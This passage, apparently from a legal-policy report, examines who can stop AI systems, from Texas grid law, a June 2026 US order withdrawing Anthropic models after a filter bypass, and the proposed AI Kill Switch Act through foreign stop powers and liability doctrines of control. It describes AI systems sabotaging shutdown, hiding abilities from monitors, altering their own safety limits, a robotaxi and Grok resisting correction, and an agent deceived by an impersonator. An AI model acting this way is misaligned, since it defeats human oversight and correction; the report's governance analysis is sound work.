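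Under the law, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which operates the grid, decides only that utilities must shed load and how much, though people sometimes call the law a kill switch for ERCOT. The local utility reduces the site's demand, and must coordinate with the customer where feasible.

Another provision can apply earlier in an emergency to sites whose backup generators can carry at least half of their demand. After reasonable notice, ERCOT can have the utility require such a site to run its generators or use less electricity. Both options relieve the grid equally well, but a site that runs its generators can keep computing.

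A site can also keep computing after a full disconnection, until its fuel runs out. An emergency as long as the one in 2021 would exhaust a tank that held one day's diesel, and tankers might have to bring more over icy roads. The law would therefore stop some AI systems in a long emergency, but only as a side effect of saving electricity. While the grid had enough power, officials could not use the law against an AI system, however dangerous the system was.

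### The export-control order of June 2026

On 12 June 2026 an order from the US Commerce Department led Anthropic to withdraw two AI models from all users. Nobody interfered with any data centre's electricity or network connection.

The models were Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had released to the public three days earlier, and Claude Mythos 5, which it had given to a small group of cyber-defenders and infrastructure companies. Perez explains that they were the same model, except that Fable had filters that passed requests about hacking, biology and chemistry to a weaker model. The government cited a demonstrated way around those filters and ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic reportedly had 90 minutes to comply. Because it couldn't sort its users by nationality, it suspended access for everyone.

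The government has not published the directive or stated its exact legal basis. US export law can treat giving controlled technology to a foreign national as an export, even inside the United States, which may be why the directive singled out foreigners.

Anthropic objected that the bypass was narrow and already known, that other public models had similar abilities, and that nobody had shown any harm. It accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a transparent process set by statute. It then trained a new filter that blocked the bypass. Access returned in stages, and Fable was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the order.

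The government relied on export law because the United States had no law about ordering an AI system to stop. An executive order published a week earlier had called for a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most advanced models up to 30 days before wider release. The order stated that it did not authorise compulsory licensing. Later in June, OpenAI delayed its GPT-5.6 model under protest at the government's request, but it did so under a voluntary agreement too.

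The June directive worked quickly because a single company could withdraw both models and chose to obey. But it was poorly suited to the danger, because a person who used the bypass to plan an attack would have been just as dangerous if they were American.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

In announcing the AI Kill Switch Act, Congressman Ted Lieu complained that the Commerce Department had had to "awkwardly use an export law" in June. His bill, H.R. 9917, would create a power designed for the purpose. Under U.S. Congress' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), it would apply to a company that meets three conditions:

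- It runs an AI system whose development took more than $100 million worth of computing, at American cloud prices, or runs a product that contains such a system.
- It offers the system to others over a network or in a similar way.
- Together with its affiliates, it earned at least $500 million from the system in the previous calendar year.

A power company or data centre landlord does not run an AI system, so the bill would place no duties on it. A cloud company that only rents out computers would probably be exempt too, but one that sells access to a powerful model as its own service could be covered. Someone who stole a model's weights would not be covered unless they built a very successful business with them. Each year, the Secretary of Homeland Security would update the definitions that determine who is covered, taking into account how developers make their weights available.

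A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop the model from producing output, cut off users' access, suspend a particular account or pattern of use, and shut the system down. Lieu's announcement adds throttling, or slowing the system down, but the bill only requires the Secretary to consider mandating it, along with disabling individual capabilities and moving customers to a backup system. The modest power to direct a system by switching off one of its capabilities would therefore depend on rules the department has yet to write.

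The Secretary could order a company to act after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence and finding that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- It does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least ten people or causes at least $100 million in damage.
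- It hides an ability, intention or action from the software that monitors it or shuts it down.
- It pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights.

None of these counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Yet Lieu presented the bill as a response to the attack on Hugging Face, which began during a test. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) adds that the test used a model that OpenAI had not released, while the bill covers systems that companies offer to others. OpenAI's critics could reply that the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment, and that the agents had left that environment. But the bill does not define "other structured testing", so OpenAI could reasonably argue that the Secretary could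 not have ordered it to stop.

The bill might not have helped in June either. The government was worried that people could get around Fable's filters. The four kinds of incident mainly concern what a system does against its developer's or operator's wishes. Under the bill, Anthropic would have needed to be able to suspend a dangerous pattern of use, which might have been a more precise remedy. But the Secretary could order a suspension only after a covered incident, and nobody had shown that one had occurred.

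A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and operating records, warn users where practicable, and confirm that it had carried out the order. The department would then check that the company had complied. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but would have to obey in the meantime. If the Secretary did not decide within five days, the request would fail. The company would also have 60 days from the order to ask the federal appeals court in Washington to review it.

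Companies would have 15 days to report an incident after learning of it. The government could therefore learn of a fast attack long after it had ended, even if the company met the deadline.

The maximum fine would be $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the rules on emergency orders. A company that earned just enough to be covered would take in about $1.4 million a day from its system, so defying an emergency order could cost it nearly 15 times that much. A company that earned $50 billion a year would take in about $137 million a day and might find it cheaper to pay the fine. The government could also ask a court to enforce the order, which would probably worry a large company more than the fine.

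The bill, which has a Republican co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, is not law. It was still in the House Homeland Security Committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants Congress to pass it in the final weeks of the session. If Congress does not, he will have to reintroduce it in the new Congress in January.

### Stop powers in Europe, Korea and Vietnam

Perez's four questions about any stop, which have easy answers for an escalator, offer a way to compare these powers with other countries' laws:

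| Rule | What can be stopped | Who may stop it or order a stop | What justifies the stop | Whose knowledge counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas Senate Bill 6 | A large site's use of the grid | ERCOT orders, the utility acts | A shortage of electricity | ERCOT's |
| AI Kill Switch Act (proposed) | A powerful commercial AI system | Secretary of Homeland Security | An incident that has already occurred | The Secretary's, largely from company reports |
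| EU AI Act, Article 14 | A high-risk AI system | A person assigned by the company using it | Not specified | That person's, guided by the provider's instructions |
| EU AI Act, Article 93 | A general-purpose model's availability | European Commission | Necessity | The Commission's |
| Korea, emergency shutdown | An AI system or service | Head of any central government agency | Imminent harm to life or body | The agency's |
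| Vietnam, Law on Artificial Intelligence | An AI system | Developer, provider or state agency | A serious incident | The developer's or provider's, then the agency's |

The best-known stop-button requirement in AI law is Article 14 of the EU AI Act, which applies to systems the Act classes as high-risk, such as some used in hiring or education. The company that puts such a system on the market must build it so that a person overseeing it can halt it in a safe state "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure." The company using the system assigns that person, and no government official has the power to use the stop button.

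Under Article 26, the company using the system must also suspend its own use if it has reason to think that following the provider's instructions could create a serious risk. But the company often can't examine the model, and the provider wrote the instructions, so the company may have little chance of discovering the risk itself. Suspending its own use also doesn't affect the provider's other customers.

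A firm that buys a high-risk system and substantially modifies it becomes the provider and takes on the provider's duties, and the original company generally stops being the provider. The original company must still cooperate and give reasonable technical access, but mainly so that the new provider can show that it complies with the Act. In the case Colgan and colleagues imagined, a mid-sized firm licensed and adapted a model, so the duty to provide a stop button could pass from the company that understood the model best to one that understood it less.

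Article 93 gives the European Commission a stronger power over general-purpose models, the large models on which many other products depend. The Commission can require the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it. The Act calls this a request, but a provider that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Even a provider that complied could shut down only its own service, not copies that customers had already downloaded.

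South Korea has the most direct provision for emergencies. Under its Framework Act on Intelligent Informatization, the head of any central government agency can require a company to activate an "emergency shutdown" to prevent imminent harm to people's lives or bodies. The company must comply unless it has good cause not to. But the government can only recommend that companies install this function, so an agency might order a shutdown that the company has no quick way to perform. Giving the power to every agency also leaves it unclear which one should act first.

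A newer Korean AI law, in force since January 2026, requires operators to manage safety risks and lets the science minister order them to end a violation. The minister can do so only after an investigation, so the power is of little use for quickly stopping a system that is causing harm.

Vietnam's law, which took effect in March 2026, divides responsibility more clearly. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system and notify the authorities, and the responsible state agency can also demand a suspension or recall. The agency can act before an incident against systems that were already running when the law took effect, if it decides that they risk causing serious harm. That power lasts 18 months in healthcare, education and finance and 12 months elsewhere. Perez finds that Vietnam allocates these responsibilities more completely than any other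 country he examined.

He surveyed forty laws, standards, international agreements and company policies on AI. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop a system or service, or to make stopping possible: the EU AI Act, two Korean laws, two Chinese measures, Vietnam's law, and a California law about labelling AI-generated content. The Chinese measures let regulators suspend a service, and the California law requires a developer to revoke a customer's licence if the customer removes the system's ability to label its output. The safety policies of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind provide for delaying or withholding new models, but none has a procedure for halting a model already running.

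The survey may have missed some laws, and it deliberately left out rules for particular industries. For example, California can suspend a robotaxi company's permits under its vehicle rules, but the survey doesn't count this among the seven. Governments therefore have somewhat more power to stop AI systems than the count suggests, especially where the system is part of a product they already regulate.

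### How often anyone stops a harmful AI system

Perez also examined whether people stop AI systems in practice, using the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports of harm or near harm involving AI. Its entries run from 2003 to May 2026, so they do not cover the summer's attacks. He excluded cases in which AI was only incidental to the harm, leaving 1,213 incidents.

In 972 of them, about 80%, nothing stopped the system. The other 241 ended in several ways:

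| What stopped the system | Incidents |
|---|---|
| A decision by the company or institution responsible | 76 |
| An order from a government agency | 58 |
| A court order | 41 |
| A platform or cloud company cutting it off | 34 |
| An automatic or built-in technical stop | 32 |

Platforms and cloud companies accounted for about one stop in seven. In most of the other cases, a company or public authority decided that a system should not continue. In 2016, for instance, Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay within a day after it began producing racist messages, and in 2022 a Brazilian court halted facial recognition in the São Paulo metro.

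Perez then considered whether someone could have stopped the system in the 972 incidents where nobody did. He judged that a stop was possible in principle in all of them. By his assessment, a stop was available but unused in 340 incidents, the necessary legal authority was absent in 506, and the necessary technology was absent in 126.

COMPAS, a program that American courts used to estimate whether defendants would reoffend, is an example of missing authority. Critics documented errors and racial bias, but no institution had the job of reviewing the program and suspending it. The 2016 crash in which a Tesla drove under a white lorry is an example of missing technology. The car's cameras did not distinguish the lorry from the bright sky, and a law authorising someone to stop the car would not have helped in the seconds before the crash.

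In many cases of "missing legal authority", the operator could have lawfully switched off its own system, but nobody had the authority to make it do so. The figure of 506 therefore measures how often nobody could compel a stop, which is the problem the Kill Switch Act is meant to solve for the largest companies.

The pattern reverses for systems that act with little supervision, such as self-driving cars, robots and software agents. Among the cases where a stop was possible but something needed for it was missing, 30 of these systems lacked the technology and only 5 lacked the legal authority. In cases of physical harm to people, 51 lacked the technology and 13 lacked the legal authority. A law that only gives officials the right to order a stop would therefore help more with a biased scoring program than with a runaway agent. For agents, the law would also have to require companies to build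 a working way to stop them.

People stopped autonomous systems in 32% of incidents, compared with 18% for systems that don't act on their own. Perez can't tell whether the autonomous systems were more dangerous or people were more wary of them. Only two systems resisted being stopped. One was a Cruise robotaxi that drove away from a police officer who had pulled it over. The other was the chatbot Grok, which kept returning to an unrelated political subject despite its operators' first attempts to correct it.

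### How far to trust the figures

The database contains only reported incidents. If a company notices a fault and quietly switches the system off before anyone is hurt, the case is less likely to appear, so the true share of dangerous systems that people stop could be well above 20%.

Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, separately classify all 1,213 incidents. He settled some of their disagreements himself and others by rules he had fixed in advance. The models agreed in about 80% of cases on what had stopped the system, but in only about 60% on whether a stop had been feasible. Two models can also make the same mistake, particularly if they learned from much of the same text. Perez re-examined 24 cases on which they agreed, most of them difficult, and changed five.

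Some of the boundaries are hard to draw. The study counts Uber's decision to suspend its self-driving tests after a fatal crash in 2018 as a stop, but not a shopping mall's decision to withdraw its security robots within days of one hitting a child. Both decisions came after the harm and kept the machines from causing more.

Whether missing law, rather than missing technology, is the main obstacle also depends a good deal on how one classifies deepfakes. Perez told the models to treat deepfakes and similar AI-generated content as a legal gap, because the main thing missing was a duty to take the material down. Both models cited this rule in 249 of the 506 cases. Counting all 249 as technical gaps instead, on the ground that nobody can reliably screen such material in advance, would lower the legal share from 80% to about 41%. That is an extreme assumption, and in Perez's own checks the share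 never fell below 68%.

The finding about autonomous systems doesn't depend on that rule. But it rests on only 35 cases, and the models were less reliable at judging how autonomous a system was. The finding is plausible mainly because an official can order a company to withdraw a scoring program at any time in the years it is in use, whereas a car or an agent may do its damage in seconds.

### Orders to the power company

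Perez identifies six places where an agent can be interrupted: the model, its connections to outside tools, the server that runs the agent's software, the servers that run the model, the processors inside them, and the power supply. None of the forty instruments covers the servers, processors or power supply, and the Kill Switch Act would not cover them either. Texas can have a utility cut power to a data centre, but only to protect the grid. The laws on dangerous AI give nobody the right to have the power cut. In Britain, Alex Sobel's amendment would fill part of this gap by letting ministers take powers to shut down data centres.

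The gap matters mainly when the operator refuses an order to stop, can't be found, or has lost control of the system. Even then, cutting the power may damage records that investigators need.

Perez proposes giving governments an emergency power to issue orders to cloud companies, services that host models, and firms that connect agents to their tools. Each order would have to specify the activity to be stopped and the reasons, and limit disruption to other customers. It would expire after a short time unless the government showed it was still necessary. The companies would have to maintain the means to comply, and could ask for a prompt review.

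An order should be specific, because a court may block one that is too broad. After the Deepwater Horizon oil disaster in 2010, the US government banned deepwater drilling for six months. A federal judge blocked the ban because the government had assumed that every rig was as dangerous as the one that had failed. The government then issued a second ban with much the same effect. A judge might raise a similar objection to an order that closed a whole data centre because of one customer's agent.

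Rules also have to cover what happens after a system is shut off. In July 2013, a train carrying crude oil was parked on a slope above the Canadian town of Lac-Mégantic, held partly by air brakes that needed a running locomotive. The locomotive caught fire, and firefighters shut it down, following railway instructions. The air pressure slowly leaked away and the train rolled into the town, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. The firefighters had the authority and good reason to shut off the engine, but nobody made sure that the train would stay where it was. The EU AI Act requires a halt "in a safe state" without defining one, and a safe state could be difficult to define for an AI system that manages a water supply or a hospital's drug orders.

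Somebody must also decide when the system may run again. American regulators grounded the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2019, within days of its second crash and before anyone had established the cause. They let it fly again in November 2020, after specifying the repairs each aircraft needed. Most AI laws have no such procedure. Anthropic's models returned in June after the company fixed the bypass and the government checked the repair, but no statute required either step.

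The more people who have the power to stop a system, the more people an impostor can impersonate. Perez describes an agent that deleted its files, handed over its administrator privileges and shut itself down because a stranger had changed his display name to match its owner's. A cloud company that received an urgent shutdown order by email would likewise need a reliable way to check that the order came from the government.

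## Does business and liability law treat a supplier's power to cut off as control?

A power company usually has no legal grounds to cut off an AI system because of what the system does. Its physical ability to do so may still make it responsible for the system, depending on what kind of control the relevant rules cover. Accounting and merger rules cover control of a company, copyright law covers control of an infringement, and data protection law covers control of how someone uses personal data.

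An imaginary chain of physiotherapy clinics illustrates all of these tests. The chain runs an AI agent that reads patients' notes and plans their exercises, so it is the operator. A developer built the agent, sells it under its own name and can send it updates. The chain rents the computers that run the agent from a cloud company, and a power company supplies the cloud company's data centre. All three suppliers could stop the agent. The developer could cancel the licence, the cloud company could suspend the account, and the power company could cut the electricity and wait for the backup fuel to run out.

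### Company accounts

A company that controls another company generally has to combine their accounts as if they were one business. In more than 100 countries, companies decide whether they have control by following the International Accounting Standards Board's *IFRS 10 Consolidated Financial Statements* (2011). Under this standard, an investor controls a company if it has three things:

- power over the company
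- exposure, or rights, to returns that vary with the company's performance
- the ability to use its power to affect those returns

An "investor" can be anyone involved with the company, including a supplier. "Power" means only existing rights that give the investor the current ability to direct the activities that significantly affect the company's returns. For the clinic chain, these activities might include opening clinics, setting prices and appointing managers. None of the three suppliers has a right to direct them.

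Being able to act quickly doesn't help a supplier meet this test. *Commission Regulation (EU) No 1254/2012* (2012), which made the standard part of EU law, gives the example of a company whose shareholders need 30 days to call a meeting and change its policies. A majority shareholder has power throughout those 30 days, because it can still make the decisions when they need to be made. The cloud company could suspend the chain's account in a minute, but it has no power in this sense because it can't decide what the chain does.

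The standard also distinguishes power from protective rights, which protect their holder's interests without giving the holder power over the company. For example, a lender may have the right to seize a borrower's assets if the borrower misses repayments. The cloud company's right to suspend a customer that breaks its terms looks much the same, because it protects the cloud company but doesn't let it run the customer's business.

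The standard lists a company's dependence on an investor for critical services, technology or supplies as one sign that the two may have a special relationship. If the clinic chain couldn't work without the developer's software, an accountant would therefore have a reason to look for other links between them. But under paragraph B40, economic dependence does not give an investor power if the investor has no other rights.

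Suppose the developer also bought 40% of the chain's shares, twelve other investors held 5% each, and a shareholder agreement let the developer appoint and remove the chain's managers and set their pay. Under the standard, a 40% shareholder has power on almost identical facts, even if it has never used its right to choose the managers and is unlikely to.

This rule makes sense for accounts. If the clinic chain owed €40 million, a parent company would add the whole debt to its own balance sheet, along with everything the chain owned. A cloud company that did the same would mislead its shareholders, because it has no claim on the clinics. If the chain went bankrupt, the cloud company would lose little more than a customer and some unpaid bills.

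### EU merger law

The EU's Merger Regulation requires companies above a certain size to get the European Commission's approval before one takes control of another. It defines control as the possibility of exercising "decisive influence", which can come from rights, contracts or any other means. A 2008 notice, reprinted in the Commission's collection of merger rules (European Commission, 2021), explains how the Commission applies this definition.

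As in accounting, nobody needs to have used the influence, but the possibility of using it must be real. However, some influence that would not amount to power under IFRS 10 can count as control under the notice. A shareholder that can veto a company's budget, business plan or choice of senior managers can have control even if it can't impose a plan of its own. The notice calls this negative control when only one shareholder has such a veto. The veto must cover decisions about the company's strategy. A veto over selling or closing the company does not count, because it only protects the shareholder's investment.

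The notice also says that economic dependence can lead to control in fact in exceptional circumstances, for example when a very important long-term supply agreement, or credit from a supplier or customer, is combined with structural links such as shares. The Commission then examines whether these links together are enough to change who controls the company on a lasting basis.

The power company could not meet this test, because it has no contract with the clinic chain. The cloud company wouldn't meet it through an ordinary rental agreement. The developer might, if it signed a 15-year exclusive supply contract, lent the chain the money for its new clinics and bought a quarter of the chain's shares.

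Competition authorities have not treated OpenAI's heavy dependence on Microsoft for computing as control, although Microsoft invested about $13 billion in the company and was for several years its exclusive cloud provider. The European Commission concluded in 2024 that Microsoft had not acquired lasting control of OpenAI, which needs a great deal of computing. In March 2025, after OpenAI had gained more freedom to buy computing elsewhere, Britain's Competition and Markets Authority found that Microsoft had had "material influence" over OpenAI's policy since 2019, but that this had not grown into control in fact.

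Under both sets of rules, dependence alone is not control, but dependence combined with other links may be. The rules differ because they have different purposes. Accounts must show which assets and debts belong to a group, so IFRS 10 bases control on rights to direct a company and a stake in its results. Merger control is meant to catch lasting changes in who influences a market before those changes do harm. If merger authorities considered only formal rights, a company could take over a competitor through loans and supply contracts without review. They can also find that two companies jointly control a third, whereas under IFRS 10, if two investors must act together to direct a company, neither controls it individually.

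### Perfect 10 v. Visa

The question comes up more directly in copyright law, because a supplier may have to pay for its customer's infringement. Suppose the clinic chain's agent copies exercise photographs from other websites without permission and shows them to patients in California. The photographers could sue the chain, but they might also want to sue a supplier that could have stopped the copying.

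The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, decided a similar dispute in *Perfect 10 v. Visa International* (2007). Perfect 10 published pictures of models in a magazine and on a subscription website. It alleged that websites in several countries had stolen its pictures and were selling them. It sued Visa, MasterCard and several banks and payment processors instead of the websites. These companies had continued to handle the websites' card payments after Perfect 10 complained.

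One of Perfect 10's claims was for vicarious infringement. A company is liable for this if it has the right and ability to supervise somebody else's infringement and a direct financial interest in it. Perfect 10 argued that the payment companies met the first condition because they could refuse to process payments, and that the websites could not survive without them.

The court rejected the claim by two votes to one. Judge Milan Smith wrote for the majority that the infringement consisted of copying, altering, displaying and distributing pictures, all on websites and networks the payment companies did not run. The companies could make the infringement less profitable, but they could not remove the pictures. Smith contrasted them with Napster, a music-sharing service that could block users, and with a flea market operator that could evict stallholders who sold pirated recordings.

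The majority then listed other businesses that the websites needed, including computer manufacturers, software engineers and the utilities that provided their electricity. It wrote that these suppliers had "the literal power to stop or limit the infringement" but did not exercise enough control over it to be liable. In effect, the majority accepted step 3 of the supplier argument, that the supplier can stop the system, and rejected step 4, that the supplier therefore controls the system.

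Judge Alex Kozinski dissented because he thought the payment companies' practical ability and contractual right to stop or limit the infringement were enough. Their rules banned illegal sales, so they could order a website to remove the stolen pictures and cut it off if it refused. A website that made nearly all its sales by card could hardly ignore such an order. He compared the payment companies to someone who carries the money in a drug deal, and nobody would consider that person less involved than the one who found the seller.

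Kozinski did not think his test would make electricity companies liable. As far as he knew, a utility has no right to cut off a customer because "its electrons are being put to illegal use". He cited a Vermont rule under which utilities could disconnect a home only over an unpaid bill.

The majority replied that businesses are generally free to refuse to deal with anyone, whether or not a contract says so, and that a test based on practical ability would therefore cover utilities too. Kozinski has the stronger argument here, because utilities are one of the main exceptions to that freedom, as the Texas rules on disconnection show. The majority's other worry is harder to answer. If payment companies were liable whenever they ignored a complaint, a business could get a competitor cut off by sending false complaints about it.

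Kozinski's test would also give cloud companies a reason to delete the clause that lets them suspend customers who break the law, since doing so could reduce their liability. That clause is often what allows them to stop a dangerous agent quickly.

On either view, the power company does not control the copying by the clinic chain's agent. The cloud company differs from Visa because the agent copies and stores the photographs on the cloud company's own computers. The cloud company could take them offline, so even the majority might find that it had the right and ability to control the infringement. The developer might also have that ability if it could send an update that stopped the agent from copying pictures. Neither company would be vicariously liable unless it also profited directly from the infringement, which an ordinary monthly fee might not show.

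### Cox v. Sony

US law has a second kind of indirect liability, contributory infringement, which depends on what a supplier knows and intends rather than on its right to supervise. In March 2026 the Supreme Court made contributory infringement much harder to prove.

The case concerned Cox, an American internet provider whose customers had shared music illegally. The law firm Morrison Foerster's article *Supreme Court Narrows Internet Service Providers’ Potential Liability for Contributory Copyright Infringement* reports that Cox received at least 163,148 infringement notices and cut off only 32 subscribers for infringement. According to the record companies, Cox disconnected more than 600,000 customers over the same period for not paying their bills. Cox could clearly cut customers off when it wanted to.

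Sony and other music companies sued Cox in 2018, and a jury awarded them $1 billion. The appeals court threw out the finding of vicarious infringement because Cox charged a flat monthly fee and so did not profit directly from its customers' piracy. It upheld the finding of contributory infringement because Cox had kept providing internet service to people it knew were infringing, but ordered a new trial on damages.

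The Supreme Court unanimously decided that Cox was not liable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026), a supplier is liable for contributory infringement only if it intended its service to be used for infringement, and knowing that some customers will infringe is not enough. A copyright owner can prove intent only by showing that the supplier induced the infringement or provided a service tailored to it.

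Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of the nine justices, reasoned that Congress usually says so when it wants to make one person liable for another's acts. The Copyright Act contains no such rule for suppliers, so he refused to go beyond the Court's two earlier decisions. In 1984 the Court declined to hold the maker of a video recorder liable because the machine had many lawful uses. In 2005 it ruled against Grokster, a distributor of file-sharing software, for actively encouraging piracy. Cox had not encouraged piracy, and internet access has many lawful uses.

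The music companies pointed out that a 1998 law shields internet providers from liability if, among other things, they have a reasonable policy for cutting off repeat infringers. They argued that this protection would be pointless if providers faced no liability without it. Thomas answered that the law offers a defence and doesn't itself make anyone liable.

Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, agreed that Cox should win but objected to the majority's rule. She would have let courts also consider whether a supplier had aided and abetted an infringement. Loeb & Loeb's *Cox Communications Inc v Sony Music Entertainment* (2026) describes one of her concerns, that an internet provider could now knowingly connect a company whose website offers only illegal copies and face no liability. Cox would still have won under her approach, because it didn't know enough about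 particular infringements for a court to infer that it meant to help.

The decision removes much of the older law on contributory infringement. For more than 50 years, appeals courts had held suppliers liable if they knew of an infringement and materially contributed to it. Ochoa concludes in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (2026) that the majority seems to have rejected this test. In 2007, a court ruled that Google could be liable if it knew its search engine was finding stolen pictures and failed to take simple measures against them. That ruling would now be hard to defend. Napster would probably still lose, because its makers designed the service for sharing pirated music.

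Vicarious infringement survives because the Supreme Court declined to review that part of the case, so the disagreement between Smith and Kozinski about the right and ability to control still matters. Cox might well have met Kozinski's version of that condition, because it could disconnect customers and its terms allowed it to. It would still have escaped liability because it charged a flat fee.

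None of the clinic chain's suppliers would be liable for contributory infringement merely because it kept serving the chain after learning about the copied photographs. The developer would be liable if it had advertised the agent as a way to get professional photographs without paying for them. That liability would come from the developer's intent, not from any power to stop the agent.

### Who controls personal data?

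Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the "controller" is whoever determines, alone or jointly with others, the purposes and means of processing personal data. The controller has the main responsibility for that data. A company that processes data on the controller's behalf is a "processor" and must generally follow the controller's instructions.

The clinic chain is the controller of its patients' notes because it decided to use them to plan exercises. The cloud company is a processor because it stores the notes for the chain. The power company is neither, since it doesn't handle the notes. The developer may be a processor if it can see the notes while maintaining the agent. If it also uses them to train its next product, it becomes a controller for that purpose.

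The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, distinguishes essential "means" from technical details, and the latter would seem to include the computers and the electricity. Essential means include which data to use, how long to keep it and who may see it. A processor can choose the hardware and much of the software without becoming a controller.

One European judgment comes closer to treating a power to prevent something as control. Fashion ID, a German online clothes shop, put Facebook's "Like" button on its website, and the button automatically sent visitors' data to Facebook. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2019 that the shop was a joint controller of the collection and transmission of that data, partly because none of this would have happened without the button. It would not have happened without the shop's electricity supply either, but the shop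 had also chosen the button for its own purpose, to publicize its clothes on Facebook. The shop was not a controller of what Facebook did with the data afterwards, because it had no part in deciding that.

### The deployer under the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act divides most of the responsibility for an AI system between a provider and a deployer, and has no single category for whoever controls the system. The provider develops the system, or has someone develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name. The deployer is whoever uses the system "under its authority", except for personal, non-professional use.

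The developer is therefore the provider of the physiotherapy agent, and the clinic chain is the deployer. A patient who follows the exercises at home is neither. The power company and the cloud company don't use the agent, so they are not deployers, although their equipment keeps it running.

The Act doesn't define "authority", but the natural reading is that the deployer decides to use the system and chooses the task. Being able to end somebody else's use is different from making those decisions. If the cloud company began using the same agent to plan exercises for its own staff, it would become a deployer, but only for that use.

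### The manufacturer's control of a product

The EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable for harm that defective products cause to people, whether or not the manufacturer was careless. It applies to products put on the market after 9 December 2026 and explicitly covers software, including cloud software.

Traditionally, a manufacturer could escape liability by showing that a product had probably not been defective when it was sold. That made sense for a ladder, which its maker couldn't alter after selling it, but the physiotherapy agent's developer can alter it every week. The directive therefore removes this defence for certain defects within the "manufacturer's control".

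It defines a manufacturer as having that control if the manufacturer adds or modifies part of the product, including by updating the software, or allows someone else to do so. A manufacturer also has control if it can supply software updates, itself or through someone else.

Suppose the developer sells the agent in February, and an update in June makes it misread some patients' records. In July the agent recommends a strenuous exercise to a woman recovering from a hip operation, and she is injured. The developer can't defend itself by showing that the agent worked properly in February. It could also be liable if it failed to send an update the agent needed to stay safe. But if the developer supplied that update and the clinic chain didn't install it, the missing update would be outside the developer's control.

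The power company's position under the directive is unusual because electricity also counts as a product. In 2022 the EU's Court of Justice held that a French grid operator was a producer of electricity under the previous directive because it changed the electricity's voltage before delivery. If a power surge started a fire that injured a patient, the power company might therefore have to pay as the maker of defective electricity, not as the controller of the agent.

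The cloud company is harder to classify. The directive treats some digital services as components of a product if the product would lose at least one function without them. This is close to a test of dependence, and renting out the computers that run an agent might meet it. The developer would be responsible for such a service only if it had connected the service to its product or allowed someone else to. The cloud company could also be liable, but only for harm caused by a defect in its service, and the ability to suspend an account is not a defect.

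The directive's introduction excludes internet access from these services because the manufacturer doesn't control it. But it adds that a product may be defective if it becomes unsafe when its connection fails. If the agent supervised a motorised exercise machine, for example, the developer would have to make sure that the machine stopped safely when the network went down. If it didn't, the developer could be liable even though the network provider caused the interruption.

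### Powers that nobody uses

| Rule | What matters | Does an unused power count? | Which of the three suppliers could qualify |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFRS 10 | Directing the company's main activities, with a stake in its results | Yes | None through supply alone |
| EU merger law | Directing the company's strategy, or blocking strategic decisions | Yes, if it is real | The developer, if it adds a large loan and shares |
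| US vicarious infringement | Being able to supervise or stop the infringement itself, and profiting from it | Yes | Possibly the cloud company or the developer |
| US contributory infringement | Intending the infringement | No | The developer, if it promotes copying |
| GDPR controller | Deciding why and how to use the data | Generally not | The developer, if it uses the data for its own purposes |
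| AI Act deployer | Using the system | No | None, unless it uses the agent itself |
| Product Liability Directive | Changing the product, or being able to update it | Yes | The developer |

The power company doesn't have control under any of the seven rules. Vicarious infringement is the only one under which a power to stop something can be the main part of control, and the Ninth Circuit required power over the infringement itself. Merger law also counts some vetoes as control, but those are over a company's plans.

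The rules that count unused powers prevent people from avoiding responsibility by doing nothing. A shareholder that can replace the managers at will may never need to, because the managers know that it can. A developer that could repair a dangerous agent but leaves it alone may cause as much harm as one that sends a bad update. Both the shareholder and the developer have an unused power to change what the company or product does, which a supplier that can only cut off service doesn't have.

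In the EU, it will soon be difficult for developers of many products to escape this responsibility by giving up their ability to send updates. From December 2027, the Cyber Resilience Act will require manufacturers of most software and devices that connect to a network to fix security flaws for as long as they support the product, so they will need a way to update it.

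## When does international law treat dependence as control?

International courts have had to decide whether a state controls people if it can cut off support or supplies they depend on. In these cases, a state had armed a rebel force, helped a breakaway government survive, or surrounded a territory and supplied most of its electricity. These are harsher kinds of dependence than a company's need for a cloud provider. None of the cases involved AI, and the rules bind states rather than power companies.

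Some of the cases were about whether a state was responsible for an armed group's crimes. Others were about whether a state controlled a territory, which would give it duties towards the people living there.

### American aid to the contras

In the early 1980s the United States backed the contras, rebels fighting Nicaragua's left-wing Sandinista government. Nicaragua sued at the International Court of Justice, the UN court for disputes between states, and argued that the contras' killings and kidnappings were legally acts of the United States. The United States denied that the court had jurisdiction and withdrew before the final judgment, *Military and Paramilitary Activities in and against Nicaragua* (1986).

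The judges found that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force. They cited press reports that the contras grew from about 500 men in December 1981 to 12,000 in November 1983, once American money became available.

The court first considered whether the contras depended on the United States so heavily, and the United States controlled them so closely, that the law should treat them as part of the American government. If so, everything the contras did would have counted as an act of the United States. Lawyers call this test "complete dependence".

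In 1983 a committee of the US House of Representatives described the contras as an independent force that the United States could control only by "cessation of aid". The committee thought this showed how little control the United States had. The judges said that a group so dependent on aid gives its supplier a potential for control. But they also required proof that the United States had used this potential to devise the contras' strategy and direct their tactics, and they did not find enough.

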